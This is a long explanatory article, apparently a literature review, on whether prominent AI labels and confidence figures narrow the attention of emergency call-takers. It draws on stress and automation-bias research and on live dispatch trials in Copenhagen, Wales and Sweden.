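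The crash happened even though several people were in the cockpit. Skitka later compared 48 pairs with 48 people working alone and found no significant difference in how often they missed unannounced events or followed wrong instructions. The second person in each pair was also doing multiplication problems, much as a colleague in a dispatch centre would have their own work.

### Narrowing under stress

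In 1959, the psychologist J. A. Easterbrook proposed that emotional arousal reduces the range of cues people use, starting with peripheral ones. If the peripheral cues are irrelevant, a little stress can improve performance, but with more stress people lose cues they need.

A call-taker under stress might therefore keep listening for the address and miss the gasping in the background. But the theory doesn't specify in advance which cues are peripheral. If she sees the caller as her main task and the panel as secondary, stress should make her ignore the panel.

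Simons and Schlosser (2017) provide a partial test in *Inattentional blindness for a gun during a simulated police vehicle stop*, the experiment in which many police trainees and officers failed to notice a gun on a dashboard. An actor played the driver as either cooperative or angry. Across all 175 participants, 56% of those who met the cooperative driver noticed the gun, compared with 49% of those who met the angry one.

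That difference could easily be due to chance, though the data would also fit a true drop of about 20 percentage points. The researchers had reasons to expect either result, because an angry driver might hold an officer's attention or make the officer look harder for threats. An angry caller could affect a call-taker in either way too.

*From 911 to Hospital* (Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) describes a closer test by LeBlanc and colleagues, in which paramedics treated a simulated heart patient. Under high stress, the paramedics still carried out well-rehearsed checklist actions, but their overall performance, communication and memory of the case got worse. If call-takers respond similarly, a stressed one would probably still ask whether the husband is breathing normally, but she might be worse at following up a hesitant answer.

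How stress affects reliance on a label is less clear. Rosbach and colleagues cite studies in which time pressure made people depend more on automation and others in which it made them depend less.

### How experienced call-takers form a picture of the incident

Hepenstal and Lincoln-Gordon (2026) interviewed four experienced call-takers from West Midlands Police in England for *A Cognitive Engineering Approach to Capture the Context of Decision Making*. Each described a memorable call from start to finish, including what they were thinking at each decision. They said most emergencies are obvious, usually within the first minute. One had immediately given a call the highest priority because of the shouting.

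Call-takers also revise their first idea. One explained that a report of a beating suggests an assault, but would probably become a domestic incident if the attacker was a family member. The category determines which form the call-taker completes and therefore which questions she asks. A wrong category can go uncorrected because its form doesn't prompt the questions that would expose the error.

The researchers concluded that software for recognising emergencies would add little in obvious cases and might help more with subtle ones. This is plausible, but it is based on accounts from four people in one force, who couldn't describe mistakes they had never discovered.

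For *Factors affecting emergency medical dispatchers decision making in stroke calls*, Jamtli, Svendsen and colleagues (2024) interviewed 15 dispatchers in Oslo, all nurses or paramedics. The dispatchers commonly complained that they rarely learned what had been wrong with a patient. They found a stroke easy to recognise from a drooping face or a weak arm, but struggled with dizziness and confusion, which have many causes. They also considered a stroke likely if the caller was worried about one, so a caller's label can shape a dispatcher's thinking without any software.

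The protocol also narrows the explanations a dispatcher considers. A dispatcher in Oslo chooses a card for the type of problem, reads down it from the most urgent description, and stops at the first one that fits. This is a form of early closure, but it favours the more serious possibility. Many dispatchers said they followed the cards exactly and sent ambulances they didn't think the patient needed, partly to protect themselves against complaints. In an earlier study of the same centre, dispatchers recognised 77% of strokes, but only 16% of the patients they suspected of having a stroke had one.

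Time pressure narrows the questioning further. Dispatchers said that a queue of waiting calls made them ask mainly about current symptoms and skip medical history and medication. They also had less chance to consult a colleague. When they failed to recognise a stroke, they had spent a median of only 55 seconds assessing the call. A rushed assessment may have caused some of these misses, but a dispatcher who already feels sure that a case is minor will also finish quickly.

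A centre that finds its call-takers settling on one explanation too soon therefore cannot assume that its AI panel is responsible. But the timing of the label may matter. Hou and colleagues cite research in which people relied more on AI suggestions when they had little time to look at a case first, and followed them less blindly when they had enough time to decide afterwards. A label that appears after ten seconds could shape a call-taker's first idea, but after a minute she would often already have an idea to weigh against it.

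### When a label widens the search

An AI label could also bring up a possibility that the call-taker hasn't considered. In the West Midlands interviews, one call-taker said that "half the people in the room won't remember" the force's category for unlawful encampments. A suggested category would help even if it only reminded them. Jamtli and colleagues similarly recommend developing AI to help dispatchers deal with vague stroke symptoms.

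Skitka's results suggest how large such a benefit can be. Of the 88 events for which the aid gave correct instructions, students with the aid responded correctly to 83, and students without it to 72.

A prominent label could do harm by narrowing the call-taker's search for explanations or good by widening it, depending largely on what the call-taker already believes. "Fall" repeats what the wife has said and gives the call-taker another reason to stop looking. "Possible cardiac arrest" in the same large type would give the call-taker a reason to ask about the husband's breathing.

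She might not act on the second label, as happened with some alerts in live dispatch centres, or she might follow it too readily. Dispatchers in Oslo already send ambulances against their own judgement to follow the instructions on a card, and an AI alert with the same authority could lead to more unnecessary trips.

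## Whether people notice and use statements of AI confidence

A confidence caveat could stop a call-taker from settling on a wrong label. In the invented call, the line "78% confidence" beneath "Fall" might prompt her to ask what else could be going on. For that to happen, she has to read the line, understand what the number refers to, weigh it against what she has heard, and act on it.

| Step | How it could fail in the invented call |
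|---|---|
| Seen | Her eyes never reach the small type |
| Read | Her eyes pass over the number, but she doesn't take it in |
| Understood | She thinks 78% is the husband's risk |
| Weighed | She decides that the wife's account matters more than the number |
| Acted on | She doubts the label but asks nothing further |

Ignoring an AI's confidence caveat can be attention tunnelling only if the call-taker didn't see or read it, and reading it would have been worth the time. A call-taker who reads the confidence number and decides that it doesn't matter has made a judgement, which may be a good one. Larger type might help her notice the number but wouldn't change that judgement.

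Small losses at each step compound. If 80% of call-takers got past each of the five steps, only about 33% would act on the caveat (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). If a more prominent display made all of them see it, the figure would rise only to 41%.

### Whether people look at the caveat and take it in

The SEEV model predicts that people will rarely look at small type beside a large label, but there is little direct evidence on whether they look at AI caveats. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) reports the closest experiment. Nineteen intensive-care doctors wore eye-tracking glasses while treating a mannequin in a simulated hospital room. They chose doses of fluid and a blood-pressure drug, then saw an AI recommendation on a large screen, along with four kinds of explanation, and could change the doses. Some recommendations were deliberately unsafe.

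The doctors looked at the AI screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. Almost all of the extra looks went to the recommendation. Each explanation got an average of 94 looks with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, a difference that could be due to chance.

Like confidence caveats, explanations are secondary information next to a piece of advice. The doctors apparently noticed that something was wrong and looked harder at the advice. They didn't clearly look more at the explanations, which might have explained the problem, but the study was too small to rule out a modest increase. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* describes a similar simulation in which doctors rejected unsafe advice more often than safe advice, though they didn't reject all of it.

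Asking people whether they saw a caveat is much easier than tracking their eyes, but their answers can be misleading. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment in which people talked to a chatbot about policy. Of those who had seen a label identifying it as AI, 97.8% remembered the label. But 29.5% of those who had seen no label also remembered one, perhaps because they knew they were talking to an AI and assumed there had been a label. About one in five people who saw a disclosure of the chatbot's intent to persuade failed to recall it. The experiment did not test recall in people who were also listening to a frightened caller.

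People are also poor judges of whether a caveat influenced them. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) asked 52 people to read short pieces of advice and rate the disclaimer's influence from 1 to 5. The average rating was 3.26 with a banner above the text and 3.12 with no disclaimer. Differences between placements weren't statistically significant, but these ratings are weak evidence about placement because they were almost as high when there was no disclaimer.

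A better test for call-takers would be to stop a simulated call and ask what number was on the panel. If the number varied between calls, few people would guess it correctly. Adding eye tracking could separate call-takers who never looked at the number from those who looked without taking it in, as some drivers did with the brake light in de Oliveira Faria and Gabbard's experiment.

### Mistaking uncertainty for a definite forecast

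People can read a caveat carefully and still not realise it is about uncertainty. *Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users* (Joslyn and Savelli, 2021) calls this the deterministic construal error, in which people interpret a picture of uncertainty as a definite value. For example, someone who sees a bar running from 2 to 8 degrees around a forecast temperature might think its ends are the night's low and the day's high.

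The same review describes growing evidence that people without special training can use numerical uncertainty to make better decisions. *The Advantages of Predictive Interval Forecasts for Non‐Expert Users* reports three experiments in which people estimated temperatures and decided whether to take precautions. Some got a single forecast temperature, while others got a range with a stated probability of containing the actual temperature. Those given the range were more decisive and better at identifying unreliable forecasts.

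A forecast temperature range has an advantage over a label marked "78% confidence" because it shows what else might happen. If the range extends below freezing, the reader knows to prepare for ice. A call-taker who sees "78% confidence" knows only that the label may be wrong, and has to think of the alternatives herself.

People can focus on a prominent forecast and overlook the uncertainty shown around it, as happened with hurricane maps in Florida in 2004. The US National Hurricane Center's map marked the most likely path of the storm's centre with a thin black line, inside a shaded "cone of uncertainty" that showed where else the centre might go. Emergency managers and residents around Punta Gorda and Port Charlotte focused on the line, and Hurricane Charley caught them unprepared. In *Misinterpretations of the “Cone of Uncertainty” in Florida*, Broad, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2007)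 reviewed how people interpreted the map that season, when five named storms struck the state. They don't claim that the map directly caused anyone's evacuation decision.

The line on a hurricane forecast map is a fairly close match for a large label on an AI panel, and the cone around the line serves as the caveat. But removing the line doesn't seem to have solved the problem. A map without it became available in 2007 and became the default on the hurricane center's website in 2009, according to *Cone of Uncertainty*, a literature review by NOAA, which runs the center. *The Hurricane Cone of Confusion*, which proposes a replacement for the map, argues that the public still largely misses the map's message after 20 years.

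One reason is that the cone covers only the likely path of the storm's centre, which should stay inside it about two-thirds of the time. Dangerous conditions can extend well beyond the cone. Someone who feels safe just outside it has seen the caveat but misunderstood it, so making the cone more prominent could reinforce that misunderstanding.

### Reading the caveat and discounting it

In some experiments, people seem to understand how confident an AI is but still don't follow its judgment. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people saw an AI's verdict on whether someone was lying, then gave their own rating. When the more accurate of two AI systems was undecided but leaned towards "deceptive", people's ratings differed from its rating by an average of 8 points. When it was very confident, the difference was 26 points. With the less accurate system, the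 difference grew from 6 points to 40.

Some of this growth would occur even if people ignored the AI, because a more confident verdict is a more extreme rating, which leaves more room to disagree. But when the more accurate system was very confident that someone was truthful, the gap was only 15 points, so people apparently discounted confident accusations of lying in particular. A call-taker might similarly hesitate over "Cardiac arrest, 95% confidence" because acting on it means telling a caller to start chest compressions.

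*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that people who had received AI advice were slightly more confident in their own decisions when the AI's certainty was high (about 5.9 out of 7) than when it was low (5.6). Even this small difference may overstate how much they used the AI's certainty, since the cases where the AI was more certain may also have been easier for them.

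Much more research has looked at general warnings that AI can be wrong, which don't specify when. In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026), 186 medical students diagnosed three ambiguous cases, then received feedback, supposedly from ChatGPT, that always supported the other diagnosis. Half of the students also saw a prominent warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes. Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it.

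The students already gave the advice little weight, so the warning could not have reduced that weight much. The trial therefore doesn't show how a warning would affect people who trust an AI heavily. Its estimate was also imprecise, since the results are compatible with the warning halving the odds of a changed diagnosis or more than doubling them.

Kunar and Watson (2023), in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, tested warnings in a task where people relied on the computer much more. In three experiments of 40 people each, participants with no medical training searched mammograms for cancers. Red boxes marked suspicious areas. Of the images with a cancer, 60% had the box in the right place, 20% had it in the wrong place, and 20% had no box.

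In the first experiment, the researchers told half the participants that the boxes greatly help people find cancers. They told the other half that the boxes were likely to make them miss a cancer if used incorrectly. Both messages were in bold red type, but they made no difference to errors.

The second experiment used stronger messages, telling one group that the boxes were accurate and that they should use them, and the other that the boxes were often wrong and that they should ignore them. When a box was in the wrong place, the second group missed fewer cancers and raised fewer false alarms. They found just as many of the correctly marked cancers as the first group, so they hadn't managed to ignore the boxes altogether.

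The order to "ignore the boxes" was a much stronger intervention than a confidence caveat. The comparison group had received the opposite order, so we can't tell which order changed people's behaviour. The statistical evidence for fewer missed cancers was weak by the researchers' own standards.

In the third experiment, only 10% of images contained a cancer. The strong warning again reduced false alarms, but it didn't reduce missed cancers. The lack of improvement in missed cancers is the more worrying result for emergency calls, because a cardiac arrest with a wrong label is probably rare, and missing one is the most serious error.

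Knowing a lot about AI's limitations may not be enough either. NEJM Clinician describes a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT. Those whose ChatGPT suggestions contained planted errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those whose suggestions were error-free. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have helped, but it didn't protect the physicians completely.

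A general warning leaves people to work out which outputs are wrong. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed research on how people respond to false AI answers and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. Describing the situations in which a system tends to fail looked more promising. They also point out that most studies measure only whether people relied on the AI, not whether they became sceptical or tried to check. In such studies, we usually can't tell at which step a warning failed.

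### When a confidence figure changes decisions

A confidence figure that changes from case to case should be more useful than a general warning. McGuirl and Sarter tested this in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, using an aid that helps pilots detect and handle in-flight icing. They note that users usually know only such an aid's overall reliability, which makes it hard to decide whether to follow it in a particular case.

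McGuirl and Sarter compared this with a display that continually updated the aid's confidence and showed how it had changed over time. With the updated display, pilots' trust better matched the aid's performance. A sudden fall in a trend line also shows that something has changed, which "78%" in small type does not. An emergency call may be too short for a trend to form, though confidence could still change as the caller says more.

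*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes a 2020 study in which confidence scores helped people decide how far to trust a model but weren't enough to improve the decisions they made with it.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports little benefit from showing people the AI's probability for each possible answer. In one experiment, people solved difficult visual puzzles with an AI that was right on six in ten. They scored 60.5% when shown the probabilities, the highest of four kinds of AI support, but the differences between the four could be due to chance. People without AI scored 24.6%.

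In a second experiment, with logic questions, people scored 47.0% when they saw the probabilities and 48.5% when they saw only the AI's answer. The probabilities seem to have made people more sceptical of the AI's answers, whether right or wrong. They rejected a wrong AI answer and found the right one more often (35.0% against 27.5%), but they also accepted fewer correct AI answers (55.0% against 62.5%), so their overall score barely changed.

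People in the puzzle experiment didn't fully use the information in the AI's probabilities. Cohen and colleagues calculated how the same people would have scored if they had taken the AI's answer whenever its first choice was much more probable than its second, and otherwise kept their own. This simple rule scored 69.5%, though it would probably do less well on new puzzles because the researchers devised it after the experiment. People had rated the probabilities as very clear, so they seem to have had less trouble understanding them than deciding what to do with them.

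*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) compared a fixed disclaimer with highlighting of low-confidence words in a language model's advice. Each of 400 people answered two logic questions and estimated the number of objects in two pictures. They then saw the advice, which was wrong on about half of the logic questions, and could change their answers. The table shows how often people followed the advice on logic questions when it differed from their first answer.

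| Kind of advice | Followed correct advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% |
| With a fixed disclaimer reminding people to check | 71% | 44% |
| With uncertain words in red or pink | 52% | 38% |

The highlighting reduced people's use of wrong advice but seems to have made them more reluctant to follow correct advice too. With the highlighting, they also took longer and rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful. This is the clearest sign here that a confidence display can add work.

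The disclaimer improved the balance between using correct advice and using wrong advice, without noticeably slowing people down. But it didn't significantly improve the accuracy of their final answers, and it didn't improve the balance on the estimation task. The researchers made many comparisons, so the one good result could be due to chance. They also suspect that people would start to ignore the disclaimer after many exposures, which a call-taker would have within a week.

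One difference between these studies is how much people trusted the AI to begin with. People in this experiment followed wrong advice more than half of the time, so they had much room to improve, whereas the medical students changed their diagnosis only about 15% of the time even without a warning.

Another factor is whether people could do anything useful with their doubts. Someone who learns that an AI is unsure about a logic question still has to solve it, and people who tried on their own in the 2024 experiment were right only 36% of the time. A warning that the temperature might fall below freezing is easier to act on, because people can prepare for ice. The call-taker is in a better position than the people with the logic questions, because she can ask the caller another question.

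### What one extra question would cost

Suppose the software labels 1,000 calls "Fall" at 78% confidence, and the call-taker asks an extra question about breathing on every one. The following assumptions are all invented:

- The stated confidence is accurate, so 220 of the labels are wrong.
- One in ten of the wrong labels hides a cardiac arrest, which makes 22 arrests. A fall caused by a cardiac arrest counts as a wrong label.
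- Without the extra question, call-takers would recognise half of these arrests and miss 11.
- The question reveals 80% of the arrests they would have missed, and causes a false alarm on 5% of calls without an arrest.
- Asking and answering takes ten seconds.

The question would reveal about nine more arrests. It would take 10,000 seconds in total, or nearly three hours of call time, and cause about 49 false alarms. Some of those would send an ambulance to someone who didn't need one, or lead a caller to start unnecessary chest compressions. Each extra arrest found would cost about 19 minutes of call time:

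time per extra arrest = 10 seconds ÷ (0.22 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 1,136 seconds

Recognising an arrest doesn't guarantee that the patient survives, and the time matters more when other callers are waiting. Even so, a chance to save someone's life seems well worth 19 minutes of call time.

The next table changes the stated confidence and the share of wrong labels that hide an arrest, while keeping the other assumptions.

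| Stated confidence | Wrong labels that hide an arrest | Hidden arrests per 1,000 labels | Extra arrests found | Call time per extra arrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 78% | 1 in 10 | 22 | 8.8 | 19 minutes |
| 95% | 1 in 10 | 5 | 2 | 83 minutes |
| 78% | 1 in 100 | 2.2 | 0.9 | 189 minutes |
| 95% | 1 in 2 | 25 | 10 | 17 minutes |

A label at 95% confidence can miss more cardiac arrests than one at 78% if a much larger share of its errors are arrests. The call-taker can't see this from the percentage. She would learn more from an estimate of the chance of cardiac arrest than from the chance that a label such as "Fall" is correct.

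The question is probably worth asking in the first two rows, whether the panel shows 78% or 95%. If so, a call-taker loses nothing by ignoring the difference between those numbers. If the protocol always includes a question about breathing, she doesn't have to decide whether to ask it.

The confidence percentage could matter more for what the call-taker does after the first answer. If the caller says "yes, well", the call-taker could accept the "yes" or spend another 30 seconds finding out what the breathing sounds like. The extra questioning would be hard to justify after every clear answer on a busy night, so a reliable sign that this label is less likely to be right than usual might help her decide when to persist.

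### When ignoring the number is sensible

The calculation above assumes that the software is well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If only 60% of the labels shown with 78% confidence were correct, 400 of the 1,000 would be wrong. If one in ten wrong labels still hid an arrest, there would be 40 hidden arrests instead of 22.

A system can be well calibrated overall and still mislead people about particular callers. Suppose the software states 78% confidence in its labels for 1,000 calls, each from a different caller. It labels 80% of calls correctly for the 900 callers whose accents it handles well, and 60% for the 100 whose accents it handles badly. Overall, 780 labels are correct (720 + 60), which matches the stated 78%, but that figure is 18 percentage points too high for the second group.

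Even a well-calibrated number can also be unhelpful. If the panel showed "78%" on every call and was right 78% of the time, it would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help the call-taker tell a safe label from a doubtful one. The hurricane cone has a similar weakness because, according to the Miami Herald, its width for each day of the forecast is the same for every storm in a season, so it doesn't show whether a particular forecast is less certain than usual.

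A badly calibrated confidence number can be very informative, but only to someone who has learned how to interpret it. *Learning to Trust* (2026) describes an experiment in which people predicted whether an AI was right from its stated confidence. For some people the confidence was too high or too low, and for others it was reversed, so that the AI was more confident when it was wrong. In every version, someone who knew the pattern could have told right answers from wrong ones 97% of the time.

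Another problem is that the confidence a language model states may depend on things other than accuracy. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) reports that stated confidence is more closely related to a model's commitment to its answer than to whether the answer is right. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) found that rewording the request for confidence without changing its meaning can move the score across a decision threshold, even when the answer stays the same. On an AI panel, such a change could determine whether an alert appears. The analysis still found the scores useful as a reason to check an answer, but warns that they can give false reassurance.

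Not every dispatch product gets its confidence figures this way. Some may use a classifier's score, which could be better or worse calibrated, but there are no public calibration data for dispatch AI. It is arguably sensible for a call-taker to give little weight to an untested percentage and rely on the caller's answers.

*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* describes a 2022 study in which people made more accurate decisions when an AI appeared more confident than it really was, possibly because people often give good advice too little weight. In another experiment by Cohen and colleagues, 27 people learned that an AI had been right about 76% of the time. Seeing its answers raised their score on visual puzzles from 37.0% to only 49.8%, and they would probably have done better by copying it. Exaggerating the AI's confidence in a "Fall" label might similarly help on calls where the label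 is right, but it would make cardiac arrests mislabelled as falls harder to find.

Miscalibrated figures may also affect how people judge cases without AI. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 people estimated probabilities for medical images before, during and after seeing an AI's predictions. They saw either its predicted category alone, its overly cautious probabilities, or corrected probabilities. As the title indicates, the miscalibrated AI improved people's own calibration, perhaps because its caution made them less sure of themselves. That improvement would be useful in training, but it doesn't make the cautious figure more accurate for the case on the screen.

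To learn how far to trust a confidence percentage, a call-taker needs to find out how often labels at that percentage were right. The Oslo dispatchers rarely got this feedback. Without it, a call-taker could see "78% confidence" for years and not learn whether those labels are right 78% of the time.

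## What trials in live dispatch centres show and cannot show

Very little research has tested AI output on people handling real emergencies. Lee, Kim and Chang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, searched for studies published between January 2021 and August 2026 and found 18. Eleven built a model and tested it on past records, three used simulated calls or scenarios, two looked back at how an existing system had performed on real calls, and only two were randomised trials.

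None of the 11 model-building studies tried its model on independent data or checked its calibration, so any confidence percentage from these models would be untested. The review left out conference papers, where much AI research appears, so it may have missed some relevant tests.

### The cardiac arrest alert in Copenhagen

The larger body of evidence comes from Copenhagen, where nurses and paramedics answer medical emergency calls. Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues ran a trial there from September 2018 to December 2019, reported in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (2021). Once a second, Corti's software estimated the chance of a cardiac arrest from everything said so far. When the estimate passed a set threshold, a computer randomly assigned the call to one of two groups. In one group, a conspicuous alert appeared on the dispatcher's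 main screen, while in the other, the software recorded the time of the alert but didn't show it.

| | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed arrests analysed | 318 | 336 |
| Arrests the dispatcher recognised | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Average time to recognition | 1.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| Calls with CPR instructions | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) |

The difference in recognition could easily be due to chance (P = .15). The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the counts, runs from about 2 percentage points worse with the alert to 7 points better, so a modest benefit is still possible. Dispatchers were no faster with the alert, recognising the arrest an average of 20 seconds after a visible alert and 22 seconds after a hidden one.

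The trial also had less room to find a benefit than its planners expected. They chose the sample size to detect a 10-point improvement, but dispatchers without the alert already recognised 90.5% of these arrests, so even perfect recognition would have added only 9.5 points. Dispatchers recognised 77.5% of all confirmed arrests, including those the software missed, so the calls that set off an alert were probably easier for people too, though the two percentages may measure recognition slightly differently.

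Blomberg and colleagues conclude that dispatchers did not comply with the alerts. Amann, Vetter and colleagues (2022), in *To explain or not to explain?*, go further, writing that dispatchers rarely acted adequately on them. That claim is hard to reconcile with the results, because dispatchers recognised all but 22 of the 318 arrests for which they saw an alert. According to the trial report, heeding every alert would have added 54 recognised arrests, but 32 of those were in the group whose alerts were hidden from dispatchers.

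### How often the alert was right

The software detected 85.0% of arrests (its sensitivity) and correctly stayed silent on 97.4% of other calls (its specificity). Both figures sound good, but cardiac arrest is rare. Of the 169,049 calls the software processed, only 1,110 were confirmed arrests that began before an ambulance crew was present. The positive predictive value follows from these numbers:

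true alerts = 0.850 × 1,110 ≈ 944

false alerts = (1 − 0.974) × (169,049 − 1,110) ≈ 4,366

positive predictive value = 944 ÷ (944 + 4,366) ≈ 17.8%

More than four in five of the software's alerts were false, even though it wrongly flagged only 2.6% of calls without a cardiac arrest. When dispatchers suspected an arrest themselves, they were right 55.8% of the time.

Newer models can also produce mostly false alerts when few calls are about strokes. *Stroke detection in medical emergency calls* (Iversen, Ihle-Hansen and colleagues, 2026) describes a Norwegian model with a sensitivity of 81.0% and a specificity of 79.6%. The researchers tested it on past calls, 23% of which were about strokes. If one live call in 100 were about a stroke, only about 4% of the model's alerts would be right. The researchers haven't yet tuned the alert threshold, so a larger share of a working version's alerts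 could be right, but it would probably miss more strokes.

### Whether it was reasonable to ignore the alert

An 18% chance of cardiac arrest is far too high to ignore, compared with about 0.7% at the start of a call. But the alert appeared almost a minute and a half into the call on average, by which time many dispatchers already suspected an arrest. To judge whether dispatchers should have acted on the alert, we need to know how often it was right when they weren't already treating the call as a cardiac arrest.

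In the trial, 1,519 of the 4,283 false alerts occurred on calls that received less than the full cardiac arrest response, and dispatchers failed to recognise 54 true arrests. As a rough estimate, alerts were therefore right 54 times in 1,573, or 3.4%, on calls where they could have made a difference. This estimate combines visible and hidden alerts, and some unrecognised arrests may have received the full response anyway, but the true figure is probably well below 18%.

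Whether one in 29 is good enough depends on what the dispatcher has to do after an alert. According to the trial report, a dispatcher who heeded an alert was supposed to send an ambulance and a physician-staffed vehicle immediately. Doing this for every alert would have increased the number of ambulances sent with lights and sirens by 2.7%, or about 28 extra ambulances for each additional arrest recognised.

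*On Assessing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare* (Zicari, Brusseau and colleagues, 2021) describes a milder instruction, to ask again whether the patient was conscious and breathing. If that took ten seconds, the 29 alerts for each unrecognised arrest would use about five minutes of call time. Even if the answers exposed only half of those arrests, that would be about ten minutes for each arrest found, compared with 19 minutes in the earlier example of the extra question about falls.

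A dispatcher who had just heard a clear description of normal breathing therefore had a fair reason not to send a physician, but little reason to skip asking again. The trial report gives no figure for how often dispatchers asked again.

### Why the trial neither confirms nor refutes tunnelling

All 654 calls in the main analysis had a correct alert. The trial therefore tested only the equivalent of correctly placed marks in the cueing experiments, where looking at the mark should help. The harm from tunnelling should appear mainly when an alert is wrong or the panel shows nothing about the real problem.

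After randomisation, the researchers excluded calls with false alerts. This made sense for a study of how often dispatchers recognise cardiac arrest, because those patients weren't in cardiac arrest. But a dispatcher reading a false alert could have missed signs of a stroke or an overdose, and the researchers didn't look for such mistakes.

The trial did not include the arrests that the software missed, about 167 of the 1,110, because there was no alert to show or hide. Dispatchers who had come to rely on the alerts might have been slower to suspect an arrest on these calls. Testing this would require a comparison with dispatchers who had never used the software, but in Copenhagen the same staff handled both the calls with alerts shown and those with alerts hidden.

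Nobody tracked the dispatchers' eyes or checked recordings for caller cues they had missed, so the trial data cannot show why a dispatcher failed to recognise a cardiac arrest despite an alert. She may not have noticed the alert, may have read it and believed the caller instead, or may have spent so long wondering about it that she missed the gasping.

The results count against a simple version of the worry, that a conspicuous alert dominates the dispatcher's handling of the call. Dispatchers shown a correct alert were no slower to recognise the arrest. They also didn't follow every alert, since many calls with false alerts got a lesser response. But a dispatcher can look at an alert for ten seconds before rejecting it, so rejecting an alert doesn't prove that it wasn't distracting.

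### Why some alerts had no effect

Zicari and colleagues examined the Copenhagen system using Z-Inspection, a procedure in which specialists from several fields assess whether an AI system is trustworthy. The group included philosophers, lawyers, doctors and computer scientists, along with two of the researchers who ran the trial. The group suggested that dispatchers might have distrusted the alert, paid too little attention to it, or tired of false alarms. These hypotheses came from expert workshops, not from observing dispatchers at work.

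Alert fatigue from volume seems unlikely. The trial assigned 2,581 alerts to be shown to the centre's roughly 65 dispatchers, which is about 40 each over 16 months, or two or three a month. Distrust is more plausible, because about eight of a dispatcher's last ten alerts would probably have been false.

Amann and colleagues, who include several members of the same group, point out that the alert showed neither what had triggered it nor how confident the software was. The trial therefore provides no evidence on whether a prominent output makes people ignore confidence caveats.

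Zicari and colleagues also report that an earlier version of the software responded to background sounds, including gasping, but passing buses and scraping chairs sounded similar and caused too many false alerts. The designers made the software ignore background noise, although they knew that some of it was a good indicator of cardiac arrest. The version in the trial relied on the words of the caller and the dispatcher, so it could not have picked up the husband's gasping in the invented call. If his wife said he was breathing, the software would probably have rated cardiac arrest as less likely.

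That is roughly what happened on real calls. Blomberg, Jensen and colleagues (2023) analysed the model's errors from the same period in *When the machine is wrong*. According to Lee and colleagues' summary, the arrests the model missed often involved misleading descriptions of symptoms, reports of normal breathing, or language barriers. Zicari and colleagues were told that it also missed more arrests when the caller wasn't beside the patient.

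All of these problems also make it harder for a person to recognise a cardiac arrest. The Z-Inspection group learned that dispatchers and the software tended to miss the same patients, though the software missed fewer. The absence of an alert is therefore least reassuring on the calls where a dispatcher is most likely to need help.

### The ASSIST project in Wales

The ASSIST project set out to examine how the Copenhagen software might fit into the work of the Welsh Ambulance Service. Its plan, *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response* (Sujan, Thimbleby and Habli, 2022), notes that the Copenhagen trial didn't investigate why dispatchers failed to improve. The team intended to interview 15 to 20 staff, build a formal argument about whether the software was safe enough to use, and test the software on simulated calls. The tests would have measured time to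 recognition, time to action and how heavy the workload felt. Three of the plan's seven authors worked for Corti.

The team used the interviews to define the software's operating conditions and safety requirements, according to the University of York's *ASsuring Safe artificial Intelligence in ambulance Service 999 Triaging (ASSIST)*. The project's listed publications and talks cover data governance, trust and safety, but include no results from simulated calls.

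The ambulance service has not deployed the software. The University of York's *More than research* explains that existing data-sharing rules were insufficient for practical use, and lists this discovery among the project's successes. The discovery may well help later projects, but ASSIST does not show how an alert affects a call-taker's attention.

### The Swedish trial of a risk score

The second randomised trial tested a display that staff usually followed. *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) reports this trial, MADLAD, which ran at two Swedish centres from 2021 to 2024. It covered cases where one ambulance became free while at least two low-priority patients were waiting.

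The dispatcher selected the patients on the screen and pressed a button. In about half of the situations, chosen at random, the software then marked the patient with the highest risk score, in red for higher confidence or orange for lower confidence. The dispatcher discussed the choice with the nurses who had assessed the patients, then sent the ambulance.

The researchers counted a choice as correct if the ambulance went to the patient who later turned out to be the most ill, judged by vital signs such as pulse and breathing rate. Ties also counted as correct. Staff chose correctly in 68.3% of 660 situations with the mark and 62.5% of 585 without it. Choosing at random would have been correct 55.7% of the time.

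This result only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.047). The researchers filled in some missing vital signs by simulation, and found that starting the simulation from a different random number could make the result non-significant. They also stopped at 1,245 situations instead of the planned 1,500, because the study had to go into a doctoral thesis.

Some dispatchers may also have repeated the comparison when no mark appeared. The computer assigned 969 situations to the group with marks and 876 to the group without, a larger imbalance than expected from chance. Lee and colleagues rated the trial at high risk of bias and had "some concerns" about the Copenhagen trial.

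Staff sent the ambulance to the marked patient in 80.9% of situations. When the mark was hidden, they chose the patient the software would have marked 54.0% of the time, so the mark clearly influenced them. This influence is easier to understand than the apparent lack of it in Copenhagen. The Swedish dispatchers asked for the mark, and following it required no extra ambulance. The Copenhagen alert came unrequested during a conversation, and acting on it could mean sending a physician to someone who didn't need one.

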